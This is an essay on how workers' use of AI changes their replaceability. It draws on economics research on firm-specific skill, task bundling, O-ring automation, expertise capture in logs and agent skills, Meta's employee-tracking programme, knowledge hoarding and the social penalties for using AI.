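An analyst who leaves may take skills that few other people have, along with knowledge of the company. The employer then has to find and train a successor.

In 1962 Becker distinguished general skill from firm-specific skill, which is worth more to the current employer than to any other. Building a sales forecast is a general skill, while knowing which regional manager books sales early is firm-specific. Other employers will bid for general skill, so pay for it tends to rise to match its value, and when the worker leaves, the employer loses the skill but also stops paying for it. Rivals won't bid for firm-specific skill, so the employer can keep part of the value it produces, and loses that part when the worker leaves.

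Suppose the analyst earns £40,000 for work worth £50,000, and the extra £10,000 comes from knowing the company. A newcomer with the same general skill would also earn £40,000 but at first produce work worth only £40,000. If the newcomer catches up steadily over two years, the employer loses about £10,000 in total, plus the cost of recruitment.

Forgetting statistics would hardly change that £10,000, though the analyst might find it harder to get a job elsewhere. The damage would be greater if the AI also explained the figures, because the analyst might then stop phoning the regional offices and so stop learning how the company works.

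### What happens when a worker dies unexpectedly

Researchers can't learn much about replacement costs from ordinary departures, because firms choose whom to dismiss and workers choose when to leave. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied unexpected deaths instead. In German social-security records, they found almost 34,000 full-time workers under 65 who died between 1980 and 2008 without a hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. Their firms had 3 to 30 full-time employees. They matched each firm with a similar one that had a worker of the same age, sex and education, and with similar pay, who had not died.

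After a worker died, the remaining staff's pay rose by about 0.6% the following year, and they became slightly more likely to stay. If the firm could immediately have hired someone just as good, the death would not have changed what it was willing to pay them. Over five years the extra pay for all the colleagues together came to €4,241, or about 13% of the dead worker's annual pay. Firms made only 0.4 extra hires on average in the first year and 0.23 in the second. Colleagues in the same occupation gained most, presumably because they could cover the missing work.

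Jäger and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate how high replacement costs must be to produce these effects, and got between 65% and 278% of a year's salary, or roughly €21,000 to €88,000 for the average worker who died. Surveys of employers usually put hiring and training costs at about one month's pay. The model's higher estimates also include the loss of an experienced person who suited the firm and the cost of keeping the remaining workers, but they depend on the model's assumptions.

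The study is less clear about which workers are hardest to replace. Colleagues' pay rises lasted only when the worker who died had been at the firm for more than ten years, which fits the idea that firm-specific knowledge matters. Their pay also rose more where few people nearby did the same job, but that difference could be due to chance. When a manager died, the pay of colleagues in other occupations appeared to fall, perhaps because their work depended on the manager.

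These were small German firms, and the records end in 2011, long before generative AI. But the typical worker who died had apprenticeship training rather than a rare talent, and was still expensive to replace.

### Removing easy tasks and removing expert tasks

AI can also change how many people are able to do the job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, leaving them with harder work such as resolving discrepancies. Their pay rose by 39% and employment fell by 32%. For stock and inventory clerks, software took over the pricing and tracking that had required training, leaving mainly counting and stocking. Their pay fell by 13%, but employment grew by 175%.

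The full study, *Expertise* (2025), explains this by assuming that a job is a task bundle, which one person has to perform in full, and that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse. If a machine takes over the task that requires the most expertise, more people qualify for the job and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

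In an invented example, 10,000 people can clean sales data. Of these, 1,000 can also build a model that explains the sales, and 100 of those can also advise the client on what to do. If an analyst delegates any of these tasks to AI, the AI does it well enough for the employer, and any successor would have the same AI.

| Delegated to AI | Left for a person | Possible successors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cleaning, modelling, advice | 100 |
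| Cleaning | Modelling, advice | 100 |
| Cleaning and modelling | Advice | 100 |
| Advice | Cleaning, modelling | 1,000 |
| Modelling and advice | Cleaning | 10,000 |

If the analyst delegates cleaning and modelling, two of the three tasks, there are still only 100 possible successors. Delegating only the advice raises the number to 1,000. The number depends on the hardest task that a person still has to do, and it changes as soon as the analyst delegates that task, before the analyst has forgotten anything.

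Delegating the cleaning doesn't reduce the number of possible successors below 100, because the job already required someone who could advise the client. The number would fall only if the employer used the freed time for more demanding work. In practice, people who can do the harder tasks can't always do the easier ones. If another 300 people were good at advising clients but couldn't build models, delegating the modelling would raise the number from 100 to 400.

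The economist Joshua Gans reaches a similar conclusion about pay in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026). He finds that changes in a job's wage follow changes in its most expert task, provided the market price of each level of expertise stays the same. Bundling can also protect the top job while eliminating a less expert one. For example, an analyst who gives AI the data cleaning may be safe even though the assistant who used to do it is at risk.

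Autor and Thompson tested their account on 303 American occupations, treating tasks described in rarer, more specialised words as more expert. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that lost their easier tasks, while the opposite tended to happen in those that lost expert tasks. These are patterns across whole occupations over four decades, so they don't show what happens to individuals who delegate tasks. Limited demand may also explain part of the fall in employment, since fewer accounting clerks may have been needed once each could do more work.

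Being easier to replace doesn't always mean losing a job. There were more jobs for the inventory clerks than before, but those jobs paid less.

The same tool can have opposite effects within one occupation. Autor and Thompson expect AI that writes code to relieve senior engineers of routine work and leave them more time for design. For junior engineers, writing working code was the expert part of the job, so the tool may reduce their pay while allowing more people to do the job.

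### Why partial delegation can make a worker more valuable

How well one task is done often affects the value of the others, but these accounts mostly treat tasks as independent. For example, a brilliant recommendation is worthless if the data behind it are wrong. In 1993 Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory of production, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, output is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole result.

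Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker with a fixed number of hours. An essay on Alex Imas's Substack, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose a job has n tasks, the worker has h hours, and each hour spent on a task adds a to its quality. AI performs k of the tasks at quality θ, and the worker divides the hours equally among the rest. Output is then

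θᵏ × [ah/(n − k)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose an analyst has six hours for three tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.5 to its quality (a = 0.5). Without AI, the analyst spends two hours on each task, so each has a quality of 1 and output is 1. If AI cleans the data at a quality of 0.8, the analyst can spend three hours on each of the other two tasks, raising their quality to 1.5. Output is then 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 1.8. It rises by 80% even though the AI cleans data less well than the analyst did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

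The formula also shows how much the employer would lose by hiring someone less skilled. The successor in this table adds half as much quality per hour as the analyst and uses the same AI.

| Tasks done by AI | Analyst's output | Successor's output | Employer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

Delegating one task makes the analyst harder to replace, because the analyst spends the freed hours on work that depends on skill. Delegating a second raises output a little more but narrows the gap between the analyst's output and a successor's, since skill now affects only one task. Once AI does all three, the analyst's skill makes no difference. Output also falls sharply, because nobody spends six hours on the last task, but the employer might accept that to save a salary.

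This supports a distinction between handing over part of a job and all of it, even if delegation doesn't erode skill. But the gain depends on how people use the time they save. An analyst who delegates data cleaning and leaves early gets none of the benefit in the table. Even if analysts use the time well, a company with a fixed amount of work needs fewer of them, as in Catrinescu's model.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, and that simple counts of the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. But partial automation may not last. The essay on Imas's Substack points out that a firm gains far more from automating the last task in a job than from automating one task of twenty, because it can stop paying the worker only when no tasks are left. A job with few tasks is therefore at greater risk than a varied one,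 even if AI can do the same share of both.

### Chains of tasks with one check at the end

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) looks at the order in which people do tasks. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps in a row, with the data scientist checking only the draft. The paper calls this an AI chain. Handing the whole sales report to AI has the same structure.

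A chain saves time because one check covers several steps, but it succeeds only if the AI gets every step right. Suppose each attempt takes 20 minutes to instruct and check, and the AI gets each step right 90% of the time. All three steps succeed 73% of the time, so the expected time, including retries, is 20/0.73, or about 27 minutes. If a person instead does the analysis in 15 minutes, the AI's other two steps must be checked separately. Each takes about 22 minutes, including instructions and retries, which brings the total to 59 minutes.

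The person does the analysis in 15 minutes and the AI takes 22, but the employer still saves time by letting the AI do it, because stopping for a human step breaks the chain. So a worker can lose a task to AI despite being better at it. If the AI got each step right only 60% of the time, the chain would take 93 minutes and the mixed approach 82, and the person would keep the analysis. A modest improvement in AI can therefore change a job abruptly after a long period of improvements that made little difference.

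In Demirer and colleagues' model, the firm may then hire one person, possibly less skilled, to oversee the whole chain. That person only needs enough skill to instruct the AI and judge the final output. In the sales report example, a cheaper overseer might approve explanations that the colleague would have sent back.

Demirer and colleagues compared descriptions of occupations with records of how people use Anthropic's AI. The tasks people gave to AI tended to be adjacent in the workflow, and people used AI less in occupations where the tasks suited to AI were scattered. This supports the idea of chains, but the researchers used GPT to order the tasks, and they did not study whether cheaper workers took over the jobs.

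### Who gains and who loses when a job changes

Two people with the same job title may be good at different parts of it. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025), Freund and Mann built a model in which workers have separate skills for 38 kinds of task. They estimated these skills from the job histories and wages of Americans in a long-running survey. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their pay as an engineer helps to estimate their coding skill, which then helps to estimate how much of their pay as an economist came from writing.

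The researchers then projected what would happen if AI automated the tasks most exposed to it, mainly information processing. In the projection, office workers who were best at handling records lost their advantage, moved to other occupations and earned less. Those who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating colleagues stayed and earned more, because they spent more of their day on those tasks. The largest gains went to people who had previously avoided office jobs because they were poor at processing information.

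In this model, an analyst who is excellent with figures but awkward with clients is at risk even if they lose none of their skills. A colleague who was always mediocre with figures may benefit from handing that work to AI. The newcomers who gain most also add to the number of people who could replace existing workers.

Freund and Mann's 2026 revision projects that moderate exposure to AI will help workers on average and high exposure will harm them, with large differences within each occupation. It also projects that social skills will become more valuable and analytical skills less so. These projections fit the O-ring arithmetic, in which delegating part of a job can help a worker but delegating nearly all of it can hurt.

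### When a retained skill loses its price

Suppose AI can now write the whole sales report as well as the colleague can, for £20. Unlike the analyst, the colleague can still explain a fall in revenue without help. But the employer has no reason to pay either of them thousands of pounds for an explanation that costs £20. If the employer only wants reports, the colleague is as replaceable as the analyst, despite years of careful practice.

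Autor and Thompson recall that factories quickly wiped out the workshops of handloom weavers and frame knitters after 1815. Those workers were replaced even though they still knew how to weave and knit. Working alongside the machine doesn't always protect workers for long either. In chess, teams of humans and computers briefly beat both humans and computers playing alone, but computers then improved so much that the teams became obsolete.

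High pay can even encourage firms to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms tend to automate tasks in which workers earn more than they could elsewhere, because replacing those workers saves the most. An employer therefore has reason both to keep a worker who is paid more for a scarce skill and to look for a machine that can do the work.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models the employer's decision as a comparison of total costs, including the cost of risk. Suppose an employee costs £40,000 a year, plus £2,000 in expected losses from mistakes and absence. An AI system costs £5,000, plus £45,000 in expected losses from errors, breaches of rules and damage to the firm's reputation. The firm keeps the employee. If better AI halves those expected losses, the AI system's total cost falls to £27,500 and the firm switches, although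 the employee's skill has not changed. The model is purely theoretical and treats the task as fixed, so it leaves out any new work the employee might do instead.

This is a serious objection to the claim. Losing a skill can make the analyst easier to replace than the colleague only if the employer still needs that skill and can't get it from AI and a lower-paid worker together.

### Uses that remain for a skilled person

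A defender of the claim can reply that such uses are common. Someone has to catch the AI's mistakes, take over when it fails, do the work it can't do and answer for the result. All of these give the colleague an advantage today, but better AI affects each in a different way.

Skilled checking is worth most when errors are frequent and expensive. Suppose AI makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 reports, and each error costs £2,000. A skilled colleague catches eight of them and a cheaper checker catches three, so the colleague's extra skill saves £10,000. Now suppose a better AI makes only one error per 100 reports, which the colleague catches half the time and the cheaper checker never catches. The colleague's extra skill then saves only £1,000 on average, even though the error is harder to find. However, the employer may trust the better AI with bigger decisions. If the remaining error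 would cost £40,000, the colleague's skill saves £20,000 on average, twice as much as with the original AI.

*Managing the Human Fallback* showed that fallback skill tends to lose value as AI becomes more reliable. An employer also doesn't need every worker to have it. If most reports can wait during an outage, a company with ten analysts might need only two who can work unaided. The colleague is more likely than the analyst to be one of those two, but the need for a fallback doesn't protect the other eight jobs.

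A skill can also be useful for other tasks. Someone who understands why sales move may be able to judge a proposed acquisition, or take on work that doesn't exist yet. About 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that didn't exist in 1940, but Autor and Thompson warn that the people who benefit from new kinds of expertise are usually not those whose old expertise has lost its value. Better AI may also learn related tasks. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who either do a task themselves or delegate it. In many cases, inequality first falls as the technology improves and then rises. The result depends partly on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at others, since workers who are good only at the task AI has learned can't move to another they do well.

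Liability depends less directly on what AI can do. A law may require a doctor's approval, or a client may insist on having a person to blame. *What Will Remain for People to Do* describes two related limits on automation: people sometimes prefer a human to do the work, and they may believe that some decisions require human moral judgement. Better AI can weaken the case for a legal requirement, but the requirement stays until the law is changed. Liability also protects whoever has the authority to sign, even if they have lost the skill. An analyst with the right licence could sign reports without understanding them, at least until one went badly wrong. Autor and Thompson suggest that, if regulators change the rules to allow it, AI diagnosis could let nurse practitioners do work now reserved for doctors, which would lower doctors' pay.

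The colleague therefore has an advantage, but its size depends on the job and on how quickly AI improves, which makes it hard for workers to decide how much effort to put into keeping a skill. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power* (2025), the threat of automation can lead some workers to overinvest in skills to avoid being replaced, and others to underinvest because the standard they would have to reach is too high.

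### Replaceable but still employed

The possibility of being replaced can affect a worker's pay even if the employer keeps them. In *Robots or Workers*, Leduc and Liu argue that being able to automate strengthens a firm's position in wage negotiations, even if it never automates, because it has an alternative if talks fail. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans is less certain about the overall effect, because as AI improves, a worker's remaining tasks may become more valuable while the employer's alternative to the worker also gets better.

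The work can also lose some of its meaning. In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), Gans models workers who value knowing that the result depends on them. A convincing machine alternative reduces that value even if the firm never uses it. If wages adjust fully, the firm has to pay more to make up for the less satisfying job, which makes automation more attractive. If wages adjust only partly, the workers bear some of the loss.

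The theory fits the radiation oncology staff who feared a job without meaning more than they feared replacement, although nobody has tested it on them. It also suggests that even if the colleague engages carefully with AI and still does the analysis well, they may enjoy it less after seeing the AI produce an equally good one in a minute. Payroll records would not reflect that loss of enjoyment, because the colleague would still have a job.

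## How delegated work passes a worker's knowledge to the employer or the AI

An employer loses less when a worker leaves if the worker's knowledge stays behind. To hand over a task, workers have to tell the AI what they want, which rules apply and what a good result looks like, and they often correct what it produces. If the employer keeps those instructions and corrections, a successor can use them, which makes the original worker easier to replace even if that worker has forgotten nothing.

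### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we know more than we can tell." *LAIbor Economics* (Autor, 2026) uses the line to separate explicit knowledge, which people can state in full as rules and procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they often learn through immersion and practice. The analyst's colleague, for example, may see a fall in northern sales and call the warehouse first, without being able to say why.

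Tacit knowledge has protected workers because it leaves with them. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, describe firms as having to "rent" such expertise by employing whoever has it. The alternative is to codify it, turning what a worker knows into instructions, records or data that other people or machines can use. Taylor needed decades of tests to codify metal cutting. AI makes codification easier, partly because a model can learn from examples of good work even if nobody has stated the rule behind them. The customer-support assistant learned the best workers' habits from their chats this way. People also give an AI written rules that they never had to explain to a colleague at the next desk.

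Much of what workers know may still be undocumented. Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers in early 2025. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80% said they had "some" or "a lot" of expertise that their employer had not documented. Workers may overrate how special their knowledge is, though, and the researchers did not check for this.

### From a correction to a new model

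*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces a single correction by a customer-support worker, who replaces the AI's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. A correction to the sales report could take the same path. For example, the AI might blame a poor March on a price rise, and the colleague might change the explanation because the northern manager had booked several March orders in February.

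1. **Log:** the system stores the AI's draft, the colleague's version and the colleague's name.
2. **Saved example:** a reviewer approves the correction, and the system retrieves it whenever a similar case comes up. Someone may also add a rule to the shared prompt, such as "check February bookings before explaining a fall in March".
3. **Training data:** the draft and the correction become a pair that shows which of two answers is better.
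4. **Tuned model:** developers train the model on many such pairs, and it starts to check the bookings without a reminder.
5. **Successor:** developers build a later model partly from the first one's output. It inherits the habit without ever having processed the correction.

A newcomer can use the colleague's knowledge from the second step onwards, so it can remain available after the colleague's job ends, even if nobody trains a model on it. The later steps mainly make the colleague's contribution harder to trace or take back.

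| Where the knowledge ends up | Who can use it without the colleague | Can the employer remove the colleague's part? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prompts and examples | A newcomer, or an AI that retrieves them | Usually, if it knows who wrote them and where the copies are |
| Summaries and the AI's memory of past work | The AI, in later tasks | With difficulty, once they mix several people's work with facts about clients |
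| Tuned model | Anyone with access to the model | Not reliably, short of retraining the model |
| Successor model | Anyone with access to the successor | Deleting the original correction may change nothing |

Ekelhart and colleagues point out that a rule requiring the company to delete its logs after ninety days gives little protection if developers tuned a model on them in the second week. But their article describes what the technology allows. They did not measure how often employers use logs this way or how well a successor performs with what a worker left behind.

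Whether the employer gets the knowledge depends partly on whose account the worker uses. The employer usually controls access to the records in a company workspace and decides how long to keep them, while conversations in a personal account stay with the worker and the AI provider. In Cullen and colleagues' survey, 60% of workers said the AI prompt history in their personal accounts contained information relevant to their work.

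### Workers as reusable agent instructions

Companies can also package a worker's methods for an AI agent to follow. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "agent skill" as a bundle of instructions, examples, scripts and other resources for a recurring job. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer tools or guidance for making them. A skill for the sales report might list the files to open, the comparisons to run, the figures to distrust and what the sales director wants on the first page. A new employee could then have the agent produce the report the colleague's way.

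A system called COLLEAGUE.SKILL extracts a worker's practices and rules of thumb from their workplace materials and turns them into a skill that an agent can run, so the worker doesn't have to write the instructions. Song and colleagues mention it as an example of what is now possible, but don't describe any firm using it to replace someone.

Their own experiment, in June and July 2026, tested whether people would agree to this kind of reuse. The 61 participants worked full-time in management, sales, human resources or marketing. Each dealt with a simulated problem from their own field, such as a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salesperson could approve. They explained their reasoning in writing and answered questions from two AI-simulated co-workers. An AI model then extracted reusable points from everything they had written into a summary, which they could edit. Most changed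 little, which suggests they found the summaries at least acceptable.

Song and colleagues asked a random half of the participants whether other professionals could reuse this material, and the other half whether AI systems could. In the first group, 30 of 31 people agreed (97%), compared with 23 of 30 in the second (77%). The AI group expected to lose more of the influence that their expertise gave them, and five brought up being replaced. Participants may have been less guarded than they would be at work, since they were giving away an hour's worth of answers to an invented problem.

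The experiment measured permission and did not test whether an agent could do the job with the extracted skill, which several participants doubted. One thought the skill would suit simple conversations but nothing that required "interpreting nuance". Much of what the colleague knows about sales may also be hard for an agent to use, because a rule about February bookings is useful only to someone who notices when it no longer applies.

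### Which kind of user gives away more

The analyst, who uploads the figures and forwards the report, leaves almost nothing to learn from. The log contains a request that anyone could have written and an answer that the AI produced. The analyst's acceptance is a poor signal of quality, because the analyst barely read the report. The colleague's log is much more valuable because each correction shows where the AI went wrong and what someone with more knowledge would have written. Ekelhart and colleagues point out more generally that people who work effectively with an assistant are also teaching it.

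Engaged use can therefore be the riskier habit when it passes a worker's knowledge to the employer or the AI. This is a problem for the simple claim that the colleague's effort protects their job.

How much of a task a person delegates is a poor guide to how much of their knowledge they reveal. An expert might spend a week writing instructions so thorough that an agent can produce the whole report, then never touch it again. That expert has delegated the whole task but has written down more of their knowledge than someone who fixes a sentence here and there. People who stay involved in the work also differ in how much they reveal. In the brand-choice study, the "centaurs", who used AI only for specific jobs, probably left less of their reasoning in the log than the "cyborgs", yet they were more accurate. People can evidently use AI well while keeping some of their thinking out of the log.

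How much this matters depends on what else makes the worker hard to replace. In the earlier invented example, replacing the analyst cost the employer £5,000 and replacing the colleague cost £20,000. Suppose £8,000 of that £20,000 is the cost of teaching a successor the company's exceptions, and a year of saved corrections covers three quarters of those exceptions. Engaged use has then cut the cost of replacing the colleague by £6,000, to £14,000, but the colleague is still harder to replace than the analyst, who had little to pass on.

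The gap could shrink further if the AI learns to do the rest of the colleague's work. It could also widen again, because regional managers leave, products change, and a colleague who keeps learning will know things that last year's corrections don't cover. The corrections may hurt the analyst too. If both use the same system, the colleague's corrections improve the reports that the analyst forwards, so the employer has even less need for someone to forward them.

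### Meta's recording programme

An employer that records its staff's screens can also collect knowledge that they never gave to an AI. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would do this. Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on internal memos, describes software that would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work-related apps and websites. Meta planned to use the data to help build AI agents that could do work tasks by themselves. It called the programme the Model Capability Initiative and said it would not use the data to assess performance.

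The software also took periodic screenshots. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) reports that one memo told employees they could improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told an employee there was no way to opt out on a work laptop. In a memo quoted in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and people direct, review and help improve them.

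More than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme by early June. On 18 June, Meta discovered that other staff could access some of the recorded data. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026) reports that a first attempt to fix the flaw failed, and Meta suspended the programme on 22 June. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that 45,000 data tables were exposed, including private conversations, performance data and the full text of employees' AI prompts. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. On 11 September the programme was still suspended, the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta was saying that participation would be optional if the programme resumed.

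Accounts conflict on whether the recordings trained a model. Quartz (2026) reported that the data went into Meta's AI training pipeline, while Token Runner found the accounts contradictory and took no position. Even if a model did learn from the recordings, it may not have learned much of what makes an employee valuable. Meta said it wanted examples of actions such as clicking buttons and using drop-down menus. Those would help an agent operate the software behind a sales report, but a recording of the colleague's screen would not show why the colleague thought one explanation was more likely than another.

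Meta also cut about 10% of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people, on 20 May. It had announced the cuts on 23 April, two days after news of the recording, so it can't have based them on what AI had already learned from the recordings. AI may still have influenced the decision. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Meta had considered shrinking many teams by 60%, assuming AI would let smaller teams do as well as before. This links the planned job cuts to what Meta expected from AI in general, but there is no evidence that the recordings caused them.

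### Workers who keep their expertise to themselves

If sharing knowledge makes people easier to replace, some will stop sharing it. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, September 2026) reported that workers were already withholding what they knew. Fast Company (2026) put the share at more than a third and said these workers feared being replaced by the AI agents they were being asked to train.

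That figure probably comes from an older survey by Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, of 4,000 knowledge workers in the UK, the US, Germany and Canada. Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) reports that 35% said they were gatekeeping knowledge to protect their jobs, and 38% were reluctant to train others in what they considered their strengths. HRD's *Employees 'gatekeeping' knowledge amid AI-driven job insecurity* adds that 60% of respondents thought their company would struggle to replace their skills.

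If this survey is the source, the later headline overstates the finding. The survey found people withholding knowledge from colleagues, as workers worried about their jobs have long done. It does not show that a third of them were training AI agents or hiding anything from one.

Cullen and colleagues tested the link to AI directly by randomly showing their participants one of two short videos about AI at work. Both videos explained what AI could do, but only one said that AI could learn this from records of employees' work. People who saw that version were less willing to document their work, give a recorded demonstration or accept more monitoring. They scored 35% higher than the other group on an index of withholding that combined these and similar answers. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could be due to chance.

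All of these were statements about what people would do. The researchers also ran a test with money at stake. Its participants earned extra income by answering surveys, which AI can increasingly do too. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the version of this test in their March 2026 paper, which had 971 participants. Among those who had learned that AI could be trained on their answers, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, compared with 25% of the others. This is better evidence than a survey of attitudes, although refusing $10 from a researcher is much easier than refusing an employer.

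The colleague could avoid telling the AI about the northern manager's habits, but would then get worse reports and have to fix them by hand every month. Ekelhart and colleagues note that where an office organises its work through an AI assistant, workers who withhold what they know may have to give up the tool altogether.

### What contracts, ownership and access to logs can change

In Cullen and colleagues' economic model, the firm can still use the captured knowledge if the worker leaves. In an invented example, a worker produces £80,000 a year, and worker and firm split it equally, so the wage is £40,000. The firm then uses the worker's records to build an AI system. If the worker left, the firm could use that system and a junior to earn £30,000 after paying the junior. Worker and firm now split only the remaining £50,000, so the wage falls to £25,000, even though the worker is just as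 skilled as before and still has the job.

If workers expect this, they withhold knowledge. Output then falls, the AI performs worse, and in some cases even the firm ends up poorer than if AI had never existed. A firm can therefore gain by committing not to train AI on its employees' records.

Another option is to let workers own their data. Of the participants who saw the video about training data, 70% wanted the right to sell their own. In the model, this solves the withholding problem but can leave workers worse off. Suppose either the analyst's records or those of an equally skilled co-worker would be enough to build the AI. The firm can tell each of them that it already has the other's data, so neither can charge anything for their own. If they can sell only together, the firm has to pay them or do without the AI, and both the workers and the firm gain. The model assumes that the workers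 agree with each other and that the firm can't get similar data elsewhere, though an AI provider with many customers might have such data.

The law mostly favours the employer. Cullen and colleagues explain that employees in the United States generally have no explicit rights over the data their work generates, and that under the "work for hire" doctrine the employer owns what they produce as part of the job. Contracts can change this. In 2023 the American actors' union won a clause that stops studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

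European law gives individuals more rights, but leaves large gaps. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for a copy of personal data they provided. Ekelhart and colleagues note that this right does not cover what a system derived or inferred from that data, and that the right to erase data has exceptions. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping only for high-risk systems, and even those records need not show which worker contributed what.

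Ekelhart and colleagues propose that systems record who contributed each item when storing it, keep general lessons separate from confidential details, and produce an inventory when someone leaves. The colleague might then take away the rule about comparing bookings across months, but not the northern manager's name. This would help the colleague in their next job but would not make them harder to replace in their current one, because the employer could keep its own copy. To become harder to replace, the colleague would need the right to withdraw the material or limit its use. Song and colleagues' participants rated such control, and credit for reuse, as more important when the recipient was an AI than when it was a person.

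Once a model has learned from a worker's correction, nobody can reliably remove it, so rights that depend on tracing each person's contribution offer limited protection. Ajunwa's *AI and Captured Capital* suggests that firms which use workers' data to automate should pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. The fund could pay workers without anyone having to trace what each of them contributed to the model.

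## What employers and colleagues infer when someone uses AI

A manager usually sees an analyst's finished sales report but little of the work behind it. A good report used to be fairly strong evidence that the analyst was skilled, but it is weaker evidence once the manager knows AI could have written it. The manager may then see the analyst as easier to replace, even if the analyst is as skilled as before.

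Suppose half of all analysts are strong and do work worth £60,000 a year, while the other half are weak and do work worth £40,000. Without AI, strong analysts write a good report 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. A manager who reads a good report can be 75% confident that its author is strong, and so values the author's work at £55,000. A randomly chosen successor's work would be worth £50,000 on average, so the manager expects to lose £5,000 by replacing the author. With AI, strong analysts write a good report 95% of the time and weak ones 85%. The manager's confidence falls to 53%, and the expected loss falls to less than £600.

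Nobody in this example has lost any skill. The colleague who still does the analysis suffers as much as the analyst who forwards the AI's version, because the manager can't tell who did the thinking. Questioning both of them about the figures would help, just as Balepur and colleagues could identify the more knowledgeable students by asking about their code. But a manager may also hold AI use itself against people, for example by assuming they are lazy.

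### Expected and actual judgements

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) call the manager's problem "attributional ambiguity" in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*. AI reduces the effort and ability that a good result requires, so observers can't tell how much of either the person contributed. Their full study, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), consists of four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

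In the first experiment, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and more replaceable. They were also less willing to tell others which tool they had used. The replaceability result shows only how people expect to be judged for using AI, and the other experiments did not establish that observers see AI users as more replaceable.

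Observers did share some of the other views. In the second experiment, 1,215 participants read about employees who had received help from AI, from a coworker or from no one. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups.

The third experiment tested whether such opinions affect hiring. The researchers asked 1,718 people to act as managers and choose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who never used it, while managers who used it frequently tended to prefer candidates who used it daily.

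The penalty also depends on the task. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, it disappeared for digital work that suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. Participants considered AI users slightly better suited to such work. An analyst whose manager also uses AI may therefore face little or no penalty for using it on a sales report. All the judgements were first impressions of strangers, and Reif told Dolan that they might be weaker among people who already know each other.

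Professional engineers showed a similar bias when judging code. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, gave 1,026 of them the same code and varied only whether its author had supposedly used AI. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no difference by age or gender. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* suggests that penalties may differ because observers are quicker to assume someone is using AI to cover for incompetence if they already stereotype that person's group as less competent.

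Colleagues' opinions of AI users could also indirectly make those users easier to replace. According to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, coworkers may see people who work with AI as dependent on it, and then help them less. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using AI for work tasks made people less inclined to turn to colleagues, although using it in a shared workspace visible to them protected against this. An analyst who gets less help from the regional offices will learn less about how the company works, the kind of knowledge a successor would find hardest to replace.

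### Paying AI users less

*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 experiments with 3,846 people on how much they would pay workers who used AI. Most of the experiments involved imaginary workers, but in the last two, participants' decisions determined real bonuses for gig workers who had written social media posts.

| Decision | Worker who used AI | Other worker |
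|---|---|---|
| Fee for a new graphic designer (imagined) | $33 | $47 |
| Fee for a designer known for four years (imagined) | $40 | $53 |
| Share of a $1 bonus for two workers of each kind (real) | $0.35 | $0.65 |
| Bonus of up to $5 for one worker (real) | $2.28 | $3.27 |

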